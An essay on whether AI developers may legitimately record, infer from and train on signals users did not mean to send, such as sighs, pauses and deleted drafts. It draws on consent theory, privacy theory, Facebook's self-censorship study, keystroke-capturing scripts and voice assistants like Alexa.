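# Consent and legitimacy when AI systems learn from signals people did not mean to send

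## Signals people do not mean to send, and what consent requires

People who use an AI system give it some information on purpose. They type requests, correct its mistakes, and occasionally press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They also send unintended signals, which are behaviours that reveal information they did not mean to share, such as how long they hesitate, what they delete before sending, and their facial expressions as they read. These signals can show whether an answer helped, and a developer who collects enough of them can use them to train a model, which then behaves differently towards everyone.

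Whether the developer may learn from signals people did not mean to send, and on whose authority, is a question about consent and legitimacy. Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine, where a patient usually knows that a doctor is about to do something to her, whereas a person who sighs at a screen may not know that an AI system is learning from the sigh.

### Four kinds of signal in one exchange

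A woman asks a writing assistant to rework a paragraph of a job application. She reads the new version, does nothing for eleven seconds, and sighs. She types "no, I meant the", then deletes it and accepts the paragraph. A minute later she rewrites one sentence by hand, but she never gives the assistant a rating.

She deliberately accepted the paragraph and kept most of it, but she directed those acts at the application, and they show only incidentally that the text was good enough. The eleven seconds are a matter of timing and hesitation. She may have been weighing the wording, or she may have been distracted by someone walking past the door. The four deleted words are withdrawn text, and they are the only signal here that she first meant to send and then decided not to. The sigh is an involuntary reaction, which she could hardly have held back even if she had known a microphone was on.

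An "unintended" signal is one that a person did not mean to send, whether or not she intended the act that produced it. If a user learns that the paragraphs she accepts train the model, and starts accepting good ones partly to teach it, her clicks become feedback that she means to give.

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1956) called events like the sigh "unmeant gestures". His examples include yawns, stutters and slips of the tongue, small lapses that spoil the impression a person is trying to make. They fall under his wider distinction between the expressions a person gives and those she gives off. She gives an expression when she uses words, or substitutes for words, to convey what everyone knows them to mean. She gives one off when others treat her conduct as a symptom of something and assume she acted for reasons other than to convey it.

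Goffman's best example comes from the Shetland Islands. A crofter's wife served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and listened politely while he said how much he liked them. She also watched how quickly he lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed, to check whether he meant it. Goffman saw an asymmetry here, because the visitor was presumably aware of communicating only through his words, while she also learned from how he ate.

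Goffman wrote that the distinction between expressions people give and those they give off has "only an initial validity", since people can fake both. He described islanders who liked to watch through the window as a neighbour approached and see him put on a sociable expression just before he reached the door. Some neighbours realised this and put on the expression while they were still far from the house. Users who learn that an assistant counts their pauses could likewise start managing them, which would make the signal less reliable and probably make the users less at ease. Goffman still expected the observer to keep the advantage, because people seem better at seeing through a managed expression than at managing one.

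Nobody thinks the crofter's wife needed her guest's permission to look at his fork. Anyone who thinks a software company needs permission to notice a user's pause has to find a difference between the two cases. Lack of intent alone cannot be the difference, because the guest did not mean to send a signal either.

### Where intention sits in research on feedback

Machine-learning researchers have made a similar distinction. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on how people give feedback to systems in training. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely.) The paper sorts feedback along nine dimensions, the first of which is intent. A person may want to evaluate the system, instruct it or describe something to it, or she may have no communicative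 intent. The paper places facial expressions, gaze and the brain's electrical responses to noticing an error in this last category.

Their second dimension is whether feedback is explicit or implicit. A rating on a slider is explicit because software can use the number directly. A spoken "I was not satisfied with that" is implicit because software has to interpret it, even though the speaker meant to give it as feedback. In this scheme, all unintended feedback is implicit, but much implicit feedback is intended. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "implicit" for expressions and sounds that people do not intend as explicit communication. Readers who see "implicit feedback" in a paper or a privacy notice therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether users knew they were giving any.

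Metz and colleagues put thinking time in yet another category, feedback about the circumstances of the exchange, such as how much the person knows. They do not read it directly as a verdict on the output. That seems right for the eleven seconds, which may reveal more about the woman than about the paragraph. Their scheme sorts signals by what a system can learn from them, and none of its nine dimensions concerns whether anyone gave permission.

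### From a sigh to a change in the weights

Three operations lie between the woman's sigh and a changed model. Recording makes a lasting copy of the signal. Inferring draws a conclusion from it, such as that the user is frustrated. Training uses the signal to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs.

In the account that Metz and colleagues give, the process starts with a measurement, $m$, which is whatever the system captured: here a silence of eleven seconds, a short sound and four deleted words. A translation step then turns the measurement into something a training algorithm can use:

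$$\phi : m \rightarrow (T, r)$$

$T$ is the target, the part of the system's behaviour that the person reacted to, and $r$ is a number for how good or bad the reaction suggests that behaviour was. A thumbs-down is easy to translate because the button already stands for a number. For a sigh, developers need a statistical model to estimate both $T$ and $r$, and either estimate can be wrong. The target would be wrong if the woman sighed at an email that arrived while she was reading. The system may also misinterpret the reaction itself. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

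Suppose the guess is that she disliked the paragraph, with a value of −0.6. Developers collect many pairs of answers and values and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the value for answers nobody has reacted to. Her sigh now slightly lowers the score of paragraphs like the one she read.

The assistant then practises against the reward model. It receives a request $x$, produces an answer $y$, and gets back a predicted reward $\hat{r}(x,y)$. In its simplest form, the update to the weights $w$ is

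$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \hat{r}(x,y)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to that request. The gradient, $\nabla_w$, is the direction to move each weight to make the answer more probable, and $\alpha$ keeps the step small. The weights move in that direction if the reward is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. Working systems add refinements, such as a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, but the principle is the same. After enough of these steps, a stranger who asks for help with a job application gets a slightly different paragraph.

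The three operations can occur separately. An assistant could hear the sigh, infer that the user is unhappy and adapt within the session by offering another version, without storing anything or training on it. A company could also keep recordings for years and never analyse them. Or its engineers could let the reward model map raw measurements directly to a reward, a possibility that Metz and colleagues mention. The inference that a user is frustrated would then happen within the training, and no file would state it.

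Recording, inference and training also put different things at risk. A recording can leak, and an inference can keep affecting a person even if it is false. A weight update is hard to reverse, because deleting the recording afterwards doesn't change the weights. The crofter's wife drew inferences and perhaps served something else the next evening, but she made no recording and trained nothing. So she and the company may differ more in what they do after noticing a signal than in noticing it.

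### The elements of informed consent

In *Informed Consent*, the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and Ruth Faden (1995) report that the literature on medical consent commonly divides it into five parts: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Someone explains the procedure, the person understands the explanation, nobody controls her choice, she has the capacity to decide, and she agrees. Voluntariness is harder to secure when the one asking is her employer. Beauchamp and Faden prefer a longer list, which adds a recommendation from the professional and divides consent itself into a decision and an authorisation.

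Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 per cent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought of it as explaining things to patients. Beauchamp and Faden object that a patient does not consent merely by staying silent after an explanation. She has to authorise the procedure and understand that she is authorising it.

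Beauchamp and Faden also separate two meanings of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives by intentionally permitting something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. In the second, it is any approval that is valid under an institution's rules. A thoughtful teenager may authorise her own treatment in the first sense even though the hospital's rules do not recognise her signature, and an adult can sign a valid form that she has not understood. Beauchamp and Faden hold that institutions should judge their rules by the first meaning, though they accept that the burdens on other patients and on research also count. Software terms of service are plainly designed to obtain consent in the second sense, and whether they ever obtain it in the first has to be judged case by case.

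On this account the woman's sigh cannot authorise anything, because authorisation is intentional and the sigh was not. People can still consent to the use of signals they do not intend. A patient does not intend her heartbeats, but she can permit a cardiologist to record them. She has to give that permission separately, after someone has explained which signals she sends. A rating is closer to an act of permission, since a person who presses a button marked as feedback at least knows that she is giving some. Permission to record is also not yet permission to train. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that consent to a proposal does not transfer to its consequences.

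In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal argues that the need for consent comes in degrees. It grows with an intervention's risk, impact and controversy, the privacy of the body part affected, and the practitioner's lack of supervision or conflicts of interest. In one example that bears directly on faces, a doctor who examines a patient's genitals for cancer without consent commits a serious wrong, but one who looks hard at a mole on her cheek from across the desk might not violate informed consent at all.

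That is hard to reconcile with the view that reading an expression always needs permission. But the doctor reads the patient's expression for the patient's benefit, in the patient's presence, and under professional supervision. A developer who profits from the reading and is accountable to no one for it would score much worse on the last of Eyal's factors, even if the reading itself is harmless.

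### Consent as the waiver of a claim

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, begin with the obligation that an action would breach without consent. People have a duty not to cut each other open, and a patient who consents to surgery sets that duty aside for this surgeon and this operation. For them, consent is a controlled way to waive particular claims, and how much of it a doctor needs depends on which claims the patient would be waiving. Lerner's review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008) illustrates the point by comparing open-heart surgery with checking a pulse.

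Manson and O'Neill also criticize the idea that informing people simply means transferring information to them. They argue that communication succeeds only if the speaker fits it to the audience and the audience takes part, so a complete text that nobody can follow informs nobody. They add that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always better. By their account, a forty-page list of every signal an assistant might detect would not be enough to make consent informed.

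The waiver view explains why the hostess in Shetland needed no permission. Her guest had no claim against her noticing his appetite, so he had nothing to waive. He might have had a claim against her filming the meal and selling the film. The view also makes the worry about the woman at her computer more specific. She may have a claim against anyone recording sounds in her home, another against anyone reading what she decided not to send, and perhaps a third against a company drawing conclusions about her mood when it has a stake in that mood. Each claim would need its own defence and its own waiver.

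Eyal questions one rationale he finds in the book, that consent requirements protect people from deceit, coercion and similar abuse. A doctor might give an honest, excellent explanation and find that the patient has still misunderstood a grave risk. Nobody has deceived the patient, yet the doctor should surely try again. Understanding therefore seems to matter for its own sake, or at least for some reason other than preventing fraud. The more practical complaint in Lerner's review is that the book contains almost no case studies.

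The deeper problem with unintended signals is that people can waive only claims they have, and nobody has settled which claims they have against software that detects those signals. Manson and O'Neill offer some guidance by asking what people do with information, since they see little use in sorting it into kinds such as "private" and "public". Their approach fits the distinction between recording, inferring and training well, because the same eleven seconds go through all three, but it doesn't explain where the claims come from.

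### Legitimacy without individual consent

A practice is legitimate when it has the standing of something rightfully authorised. Consent from each person affected is one source of that standing. Eyal describes informed consent as a legitimacy requirement for certain actions, and his examples include many that do not require it. American rules let review boards waive consent for research that carries no more than minimal risk. Cities change traffic rules without asking each resident, even when the changes affect accident rates. In studies of anonymised health records, the main danger is a security breach, a risk few patients could judge for themselves. Eyal suggests legal and technical safeguards for such studies, with democratic decisions about any remaining risk.

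The authority in these cases does not come from benefit alone. A review board, legislature or city government, separate from the party who gains from the practice, set or checked the terms. A developer without individual consent would have to show something similar. A statute might be enough, or an agreement that the affected people's representatives negotiated and can reopen, but a rule that the developer wrote for itself would not be, however sensible.

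Defenders of an arrangement that lacks consent can argue for its benefits openly, though they may be tempted to call it consent anyway. Eyal discusses policies under which hospitals take organs from the dead unless they had objected, which supporters often defend as "presumed consent". He notes that supporters don't need the phrase, because they can argue that a transplant does enormous good to the recipient and little harm to the donor. That argument is also easier to test, since anyone can ask whether the good is as large as supporters believe. Improving the paragraphs in job applications does less good than a kidney transplant, so the same argument gives weaker support to an AI system that learns to do it.

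Individual consent is also not always enough to make a practice legitimate. The woman can waive only her own claims, not those of a colleague whose voice the microphone picks up along with her sigh.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worked out in the 2000s, is the most developed account in privacy theory of what claims people have over information they give off. She holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the norms of the social context it comes from, whether or not the information is secret or the individual controls it.

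Nissenbaum describes any flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the subject (the person the information is about), the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is shared). When a patient tells her doctor about a symptom, she is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the principle is confidentiality. The flow is still appropriate if the doctor tells a specialist who will treat the patient, but not if the doctor tells the patient's employer, even though the information is the same. Consent is one transmission principle; others include exchange for payment, legal compulsion, and an expectation that both sides will share.

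To test a new practice, an assessor first describes the flow it creates in terms of the five parameters. She then identifies the context and its purposes, and finds the norms that already govern flows of that type within it. If the practice departs from those norms on any parameter, she presumes against it. To decide whether that presumption should give way, she asks how the change affects people's interests, their freedoms and the balance of power between them, and whether it serves the purposes of the context better than the old norms did. A practice that breaks with custom can pass if it does well enough on those two questions, so it is unfair to call the theory simply conservative.

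Unintended signals complicate even the first step of the description, identifying the sender. The woman sent her request, but it is less clear that she sent the pause. Her computer sent that data, and she was only its subject. "Eleven seconds" and "frustrated" are also different types of information, so a company that infers her frustration from the length of the pause has created a new flow.

Choosing the context is harder still, because a writing assistant resembles several older things whose norms conflict. A human editor sitting across the table would have noticed the sigh, and nobody would have minded, while a typewriter could not have detected it. The four deleted words show the conflict most clearly. If using the assistant is like talking to someone, she broke off a sentence in front of a listener, who can hardly be blamed for hearing it. But if it is like writing a letter, she threw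 away a draft, and people do not expect the post office to read their discarded drafts.

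## Facebook's record of posts that were typed and not published

People discard a lot of drafts. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) counted how many over seventeen days in July 2012 to learn how often people write something on the site and then decide not to share it. Sauvik Das was then a summer intern at the company, and Adam Kramer was one of its data scientists.

### What Das and Kramer counted

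Das and Kramer took a random sample of about five million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain, and added code to the Facebook boxes for writing a new post and for commenting on an existing one. The code registered a draft once it contained at least five characters. If the user had not shared it within the next ten minutes, the draft counted as "censored". The code ran in the user's browser, and Das and Kramer state that the browser sent Facebook only a record of whether there had been any text, never the words or the keystrokes. They also collected where the user had typed the draft, such as on their own timeline or on a friend's.

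The necessary profile data was available for 3.9 million of the users studied, and 71 per cent of them held back at least one post or comment. Users withheld 33 per cent of the posts they began and 13 per cent of the comments.

Das and Kramer think these rates are too high, because the measure is crude. It counted someone who typed "happy birthday", answered the phone and forgot about the post as a self-censor. It also counted someone who finished a post after eleven minutes, though Das and Kramer argue that she did censor it for a while. The measure probably also missed some real cases. If a user typed an insult, deleted it and posted something kinder a minute later, the code presumably didn't count this as self-censorship, because the user had shared a post.

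Das and Kramer explain the pattern mainly by the audience people have in mind. Users withheld 34 per cent of status updates, which almost any friend might read, but only 25 per cent of posts on a particular friend's timeline. Das and Kramer were surprised that posts to groups had the highest rate, 38 per cent, because a group is a well-defined audience. They suggest that people doubt whether a thought is relevant enough for a group with a narrow topic. They had also expected people who sorted their friends into lists to withhold less, but those people withheld more, as did users with many separate circles of friends. These are all correlations, and Das and Kramer do not claim to know the causes.

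In their account of the method, they mention no notice to users and no request for permission. They say the method was light enough not to affect anyone's experience of the site, which also means that nobody would have noticed it. When Slate (2013) asked Facebook about this, a representative answered that withholding a post is a kind of interaction and that the privacy policy covered it. The policy referred to data the company receives when people "view or otherwise interact with things". At best that is consent in the institutional sense that Beauchamp and Faden describe, approval that is valid under an institution's rules. It is hard to see how a user could have understood from those words that she was authorising a record of the things she decided not to say.

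The study's purpose also matters. Das and Kramer write that a social network "loses value from the lack of content generation", and *Slate* accused them of treating users' discretion as a defect to engineer away, which is a little unfair. They accept that some self-censorship is fortunate and say it would be inappropriate to try to lower the overall rate. They would rather help people like a student who wants to advertise an event to a few interested friends but keeps quiet for fear of annoying the rest. But under this plan Facebook decides which self-censorship is regrettable, and Facebook gains when people post more.

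### Whether recording that someone held back is milder

Recording only that someone held back a post seems milder than keeping the words. A yes-or-no value cannot reveal a confession or an insult, and employers and courts can do little with the fact that a person once typed five characters and stopped.

The difference shrinks when the record has more detail. Suppose a man opens the comment box under his former wife's photographs on nine evenings, types something each time, and leaves. He would probably hate for her to see a list of those evenings, even if it contained none of his words. Tact often depends on the other person not knowing that anything was held back. Das and Kramer collected less revealing data. They report recording the type of place where a user typed, not the particular friend, and they analysed the data without access to any specific user's activity. But they related the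 counts to users' age, gender and number of friends, and in a smaller group to politics, so the record supported inferences about what sorts of people hold back posts, and where.

A yes-or-no record can still be useful for training a model, because a reward signal is a number. If people often begin a reply to a certain kind of answer and then delete it, a developer could treat each deletion as a small negative reward without reading the text. The record therefore protects people's secrets fairly well, but it doesn't keep their withdrawn text from affecting how a model is trained.

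It also depends on the company's restraint. *Slate* pointed out that code able to detect text in a box can also send that text. Facebook said it was not collecting the text, and nothing in the study contradicts this. Later measurements showed that other companies' code did send what people typed.

### How a page captures text before anyone submits it

A web page usually includes small programs, called scripts, which run in the visitor's browser. The site's owner writes some of them, and other companies supply the rest, typically for advertising or measuring traffic. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) explain how such a script can capture typing. The script registers an event listener, which is an instruction to the browser to run a certain function whenever a certain event happens, such as a key press. When the visitor presses a key, the browser runs the function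 and passes it the key, before the rest of the page has handled the keystroke. The function can then immediately send that letter to a remote server, even if the visitor never presses "submit". Deleting the text afterwards does not remove it from the server.

Scripts can also read the whole contents of a text box at intervals. Many uses of these techniques are harmless, and some help the person typing. For example, an email program that saves drafts sends unfinished text to a server, so people can recover it if their computer crashes. *Slate* contrasted Google, which stored drafts for the user's benefit, with Facebook, whose users neither expected the collection nor gained from it.

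Session replay products, which let a site's owner watch a recording of someone's visit, depend on this kind of capture. In *No boundaries* (2017), Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan examined seven companies that sold such tools and found the tools in use on 482 of the 50,000 most popular websites. The scripts recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, scrolling and the contents of the page, and they collected text from forms before the visitor submitted it. On the account page of Bonobos, a clothing shop, credit card numbers went to the replay company digit by digit as the customer typed.

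The replay companies tried to leave out sensitive material. All of them automatically excluded password boxes, but they could still record a password if a mobile-friendly login form showed it as ordinary text. Two of the companies replaced everything a visitor typed with masking text of the same length. This is similar to Facebook's approach of recording the presence of text but not its content, although the mask still revealed the length of each entry.

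*Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether companies collect text that visitors type into websites but never submit. An automated browser visited the 100,000 most popular websites, typed into email and password fields at a human pace, and did not submit the forms. The researchers then searched the outgoing traffic for what the browser had typed. Tracking and marketing companies received the email address without the visitor's consent on 1,844 sites when the browser connected from the European Union, and on 2,950 when it connected from the United States. Session replay scripts also collected passwords on 52 sites, apparently by accident. Fortune (2022) reported that the same researchers later found Meta and TikTok trackers also taking data from forms.

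The practice has continued. Munir and colleagues also typed text without submitting it, on 15,000 sites, and found that at least 3.18 per cent of the sites passed the intercepted text to another company. They chose their criteria to match California's wiretapping statute, which people have used to sue over session replay. About 39 per cent of the sites had listeners from other companies that could have intercepted keystrokes, so most of the scripts that could do this did not visibly do it. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could recognise text only in encodings they checked for.

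### What chatbots receive

Some AI chatbots' web pages carry the same tools. In April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, submitted the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to each, and captured the traffic (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). Seventeen shared some information with at least one other company. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier, which does not by itself reveal what anyone wrote but lets the recipient tell one conversation from another.

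Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, had Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool, installed on their conversation pages. Clarity received readable text from both the prompt and the answer, along with the user's name and email address. All three companies name some outside recipients of data in their privacy policies, but none names Clarity. Microsoft's Copilot also uses Clarity, but Jazlan and colleagues saw no plain conversation text in what it sent. They repeated the test in private mode on the seven chatbots that offered one, which did not include Genspark, SeaArt or ChatOn, and found no conversation content or user identity reaching outside companies.

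None of this shows that a chatbot receives text its user deletes. Jazlan and colleagues submitted every prompt, so they traced only text the user had chosen to send. Given what Englehardt and colleagues found, a replay tool on a chat page might well capture drafts too, but they did not test Clarity, and these tools can be set up in different ways. Jazlan and colleagues also looked mainly for data that reached outside companies, so their results provide little evidence about what chatbot developers collect for themselves, though the developer is the party most likely to train on a deleted sentence.

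There is weak evidence about whether chatbots collect text before users send it. *i watched ai chatbots watch me* describes traffic recorded from one person's use of several chatbots, including requests for autocomplete suggestions before a message was sent. Grok, xAI's chatbot, made especially many. This is plausible, because software usually needs the beginning of a sentence to suggest the end of it. But it is one uncontrolled capture, and the text in a request may not be kept once the suggestion has appeared. Users have made broader claims online that chatbots read everything they type, but these are untested.

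A researcher could easily run a better test by typing a unique phrase into each chatbot, deleting it before sending it, and searching the traffic for it, much as Senol and colleagues did with email addresses. This would show whether the developer receives deleted text, but not whether the developer keeps it or trains on it, because both happen on machines that outsiders cannot inspect. To learn that, the public would need the company's documents or an audit.

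### Deleting as a way of refusing

A user may have a claim that chatbots should not record or use the words she deletes, whether or not they do so today. The best candidate is a claim to control how she presents herself.

Thomas Nagel, in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), argues that social life depends on people leaving most of what they think unsaid. Everyone has more hostile, lustful and silly thoughts than they could decently express. People can share a public space partly because they keep such thoughts out of it. Nagel does not consider this dishonest, since everyone knows that everyone does it. On this view, a person who types an insult and then deletes it has successfully exercised the restraint that social life depends on.

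In *The Genesis of Shame* (2001), J. David Velleman connects this selection to being a person. To deal with others as a person, someone has to be able to choose which of her impulses to act out in front of them. For Velleman, shame is the anxiety of seeing that ability fail. In his reading, Adam and Eve cover themselves because their bodies can show desires they did not choose to show. A person can therefore feel shame at exposure without thinking that what came out was bad. The story fits a sigh more closely than a deletion, because a sigh escapes the person's control from the start, while someone who deletes a sentence succeeds in controlling what she shows until a hidden recording undoes it.

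In *What Is the Right to Privacy?* (2015), Andrei Marmor argues that the right to privacy protects people's interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. On his account, someone violates this right by manipulating the environment, without adequate justification, in a way that significantly reduces that control. This explains why the hostess in Shetland did nothing wrong when she watched her guest eat, since she did not manipulate the guest's environment.

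Most people expect their words to leave them only when they press "Post" or "Send", so code that quietly sends the words earlier takes away control they reasonably thought they had. A company could reply that it did not interfere with anyone's environment either, because it built the text box and users chose to type in it, but they made that choice expecting the box to work as text boxes normally do. Suggestions that appear as someone types are a partial exception, since she can at least see that software is responding to what she types.

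There is evidence that people withhold posts for reasons of self-presentation. In *The Post that Wasn't*, Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues asked 18 Facebook users about things they had thought of sharing but did not. According to Das and Kramer's summary, participants wanted to avoid arguments, offending or boring people, or posting things that did not fit how they wanted to appear. Some gave up because posting was inconvenient. The sample is too small to establish how common each reason was, but the reasons other than inconvenience look like decisions about an audience.

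Deleting a draft is a stronger sign of refusal than staying silent. Someone who never clicks a thumbs-down has expressed nothing about whether a company may learn from her, so one could at least argue that she tacitly consented. But someone who typed a sentence, could have posted it and erased it instead has declined to communicate it. Using the sentence anyway looks like overriding her refusal, which is the main reason to consider a rule against training on withdrawn text.

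It matters whom the user refused. Facebook users who withheld a status update were mostly worried about friends and relatives, and some might not have minded the company knowing. With a chatbot, the user is withholding words from the system that would learn from them, or the company behind it, so the refusal is much more direct. But many deletions are only edits. When the woman with the job application deleted "no, I meant the", she may have been looking for a better phrase and then lost interest. A developer cannot tell from the keystrokes which deletions were refusals, which is a reason to treat them all as refusals unless wrongly ignoring harmless edits turns out to have serious drawbacks.

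### Whether deleted text is abandoned

A developer might argue instead that someone who throws a thing away gives up her claims to it, so anyone may take it. American courts have considered versions of this argument for rubbish and for human tissue.

In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), police suspected a man of dealing drugs and asked the regular refuse collector to hand over the bags the suspect had left at the kerb. The United States Supreme Court held that the police did not need a warrant to search them. The majority reasoned that people who leave rubbish in the street cannot reasonably expect it to stay private, because they expose it to animals, children and scavengers, and hand it to a collector who may do as he likes with it. Two justices dissented, partly because they thought most people would be appalled to find a stranger going through their bins.

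Deleted text does not fit that reasoning well. Greenwood left his trash bags where anyone could open them, whereas someone who deletes a sentence is trying to destroy it. A stranger can read the sentence only if software copied it first, and the writer did nothing to make that copy available. The case also concerned what police may search without a warrant, so it does not settle whether a company may use deleted text to improve a product.

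The facts of *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) are closer to a developer's position. Doctors removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia, and his physician used the cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. The Supreme Court of California rejected Moore's claim that the defendants had taken his property, but held that he could sue his physician for failing to disclose, before he agreed to the procedures, a research and financial interest in his cells. Similarly, even if nobody owns a deleted sentence, the developer might still owe the user an explanation of what it wants the sentence for. The parallel is imperfect, because a doctor owes a patient a special duty of loyalty, and courts do not generally think software companies owe their users one.

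Police sometimes collect DNA from a cigarette end or a coffee cup and treat it as something the suspect chose to abandon. In *Reclaiming "Abandoned" DNA* (2006), the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh objects that people shed DNA constantly and cannot stop, so leaving it somewhere is not evidence that they meant to give up the information in it. Her objection applies almost unchanged to sighs, pauses and other involuntary reactions.

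The objection that people never chose to discard their data applies less well to deleted text, because people do choose to delete. A defender of the abandonment argument could say that this is the one unintended signal people did discard. But they deleted the words because they did not want anyone to have them, so a developer who treats the deletion as giving the words away is treating a decision to keep something private as permission to take it.

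## Voice assistants that hear sighs, interruptions and bystanders

Someone typing can delete a sentence before sending it, but someone talking to a voice assistant can't. Suppose a man cooking dinner asks his smart speaker how long to roast a chicken, and the assistant begins with advice on choosing one. He sighs, waits a few seconds, then talks over it: "How long, though?" His sister is at the kitchen table, on the phone with a friend who doesn't know the speaker is there. Besides his words, the microphone picks up his tone of voice, the sigh, the length of the pause, when he interrupted, and his sister's half of the call.

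The man meant to talk to the assistant, but smart speakers can also record people who did not. They start recording when they detect a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", and the software sometimes mistakes another sound for it, an error known as a false accept.

How much of the sound a voice assistant picks up affects its answer depends on its design. Older assistants convert speech to text and work from the text, so sighs are lost in the conversion. Newer speech-to-speech models process the sound itself and can respond to how a person says something. But developers found ways to learn from dissatisfied users well before these newer models.

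### How Alexa learned from people who tried again

Amazon engineers built a system that corrected Alexa's mistakes using what customers did next. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) give the example of a request that Alexa transcribed as "play maj and dragons". When Alexa found no such band, some customers gave up, some asked for pop music instead, and some repeated themselves more clearly until they got Imagine Dragons. Those who repeated themselves supplied a correction, though they were only trying to hear the band.

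To collect such corrections, the engineers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. They converted each request into a structured interpretation (play music, album name, "Despicable Me"), so that different wordings of the same request counted together. They then linked the interpretations in a graph, where each arrow from one interpretation to another gives the probability that customers who made the first request made the second one next.

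Every session in the graph ends in either failure or success. The engineers marked a failure when a customer cut Alexa off with a word like "stop", or gave up after Alexa had failed to carry out a request. They marked everything else as a success. The score for replacing a request $s$ with another request $t$ is then

$$P(+ \mid t) \sum_{n} P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$$

Here $P(+ \mid t)$ is the probability that a session ends in success right after $t$, and $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability that a customer gets from $s$ to $t$ in exactly $n$ steps. Suppose 60 per cent of customers who hit the "maj and dragons" error ask for Imagine Dragons next, and 90 per cent of requests for Imagine Dragons end in success. If we ignore longer routes, the replacement scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The original request almost never succeeds, so the system stores the pair and makes the substitution for every customer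 from then on. It doesn't ask customers first, because the engineers thought a request for confirmation would itself annoy people.

Ponnusamy and colleagues had 5,679 of the system's rewrites checked and estimated that 93.4 per cent were accurate, compared with 55.2 per cent for a neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting cut the rate of failed requests by over 30 per cent. Three months after release, rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1. In one of the bad rewrites, people who asked for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" got "Carter Four". The engineers suggest that requests for some music had failed for a while and customers had settled for something similar.

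This method did not use sighs or tone of voice. Ponnusamy and colleagues call "stop" explicit feedback, but a customer who says it wants the music to stop and may not mean to rate the system. Their rule for success is more questionable, because a customer who sighs and puts up with the wrong song counts as satisfied. Tacit consent also treats silence as agreement, but only when people understand that their silence will be taken that way, and few Alexa customers can have known that.

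Still, this is one of the mildest forms of learning from implicit feedback. The engineers required each correction to draw on a minimum number of customers, so it revealed little about any one of them. Learning this way also reduced the need for employees to listen to and transcribe recordings. Amazon could remove a bad correction quickly because the corrections were stored in a database that the engineers updated daily, not in a model's weights.

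The method had a flaw that matters for any system that learns from reactions. Once the system began rewriting requests, customers were reacting to the rewritten request instead of their own, so it learned from reactions it had helped to cause. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) report that this produced errors over time, and that a version that accounted for its own rewrites reduced defects by up to 31 per cent.

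### What newer assistants detect, keep and train on

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), they can follow pauses, interruptions and changes of pace. In *Introducing GPT-Live*, OpenAI adds that the assistant can stay quiet when the user needs a moment to think. This requires the model to treat the user's silence as information.

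Google advertises emotion detection more openly. Developers who build on its Gemini models can turn on Affective Dialog, which, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, makes the model try to understand and respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. Google Cloud suggests using it to calm stressful support calls. Developers, not callers, turn the feature on, so callers may never know about it. These descriptions come from the seller and do not establish how accurately the models read mood.

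Companies differ on what they do with the sound afterwards. OpenAI says in its help page *ChatGPT Voice* that it keeps audio clips from live conversations for 30 days and trains on them only if the user chooses to share them. It may train on transcripts if a separate, more general setting is on. OpenAI warns that transcripts are not verbatim, so a transcript would probably omit the man's sigh but include "How long, though?" A user who keeps his recordings out of training may therefore still contribute his interruptions and second attempts.

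Anthropic's rule for dictation, which turns a user's spoken prompt into text, is similar. In *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, Anthropic promises to delete the audio after transcription and never to train on the voice, though it may train on the text if the user has allowed that. By contrast, the French company Mistral says in *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?* that it may train on recordings from its free, Pro and Student plans unless the user opts out. An earlier Mistral help page, *Are my voice messages private?*, promised not to train on recordings by default, so someone who read only that page would now be wrong about how Mistral may use her recordings.

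OpenAI's help page covers audio, video and transcripts but has no category for conclusions the model draws, such as "this user is frustrated". If the model never records such a conclusion, a user can hardly ask OpenAI to delete it.

### The case over Alexa's recordings

In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon kept Alexa users' recordings and transcripts forever by default and used them to improve Alexa for everyone. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and their recordings were especially useful for training because children speak differently from adults.

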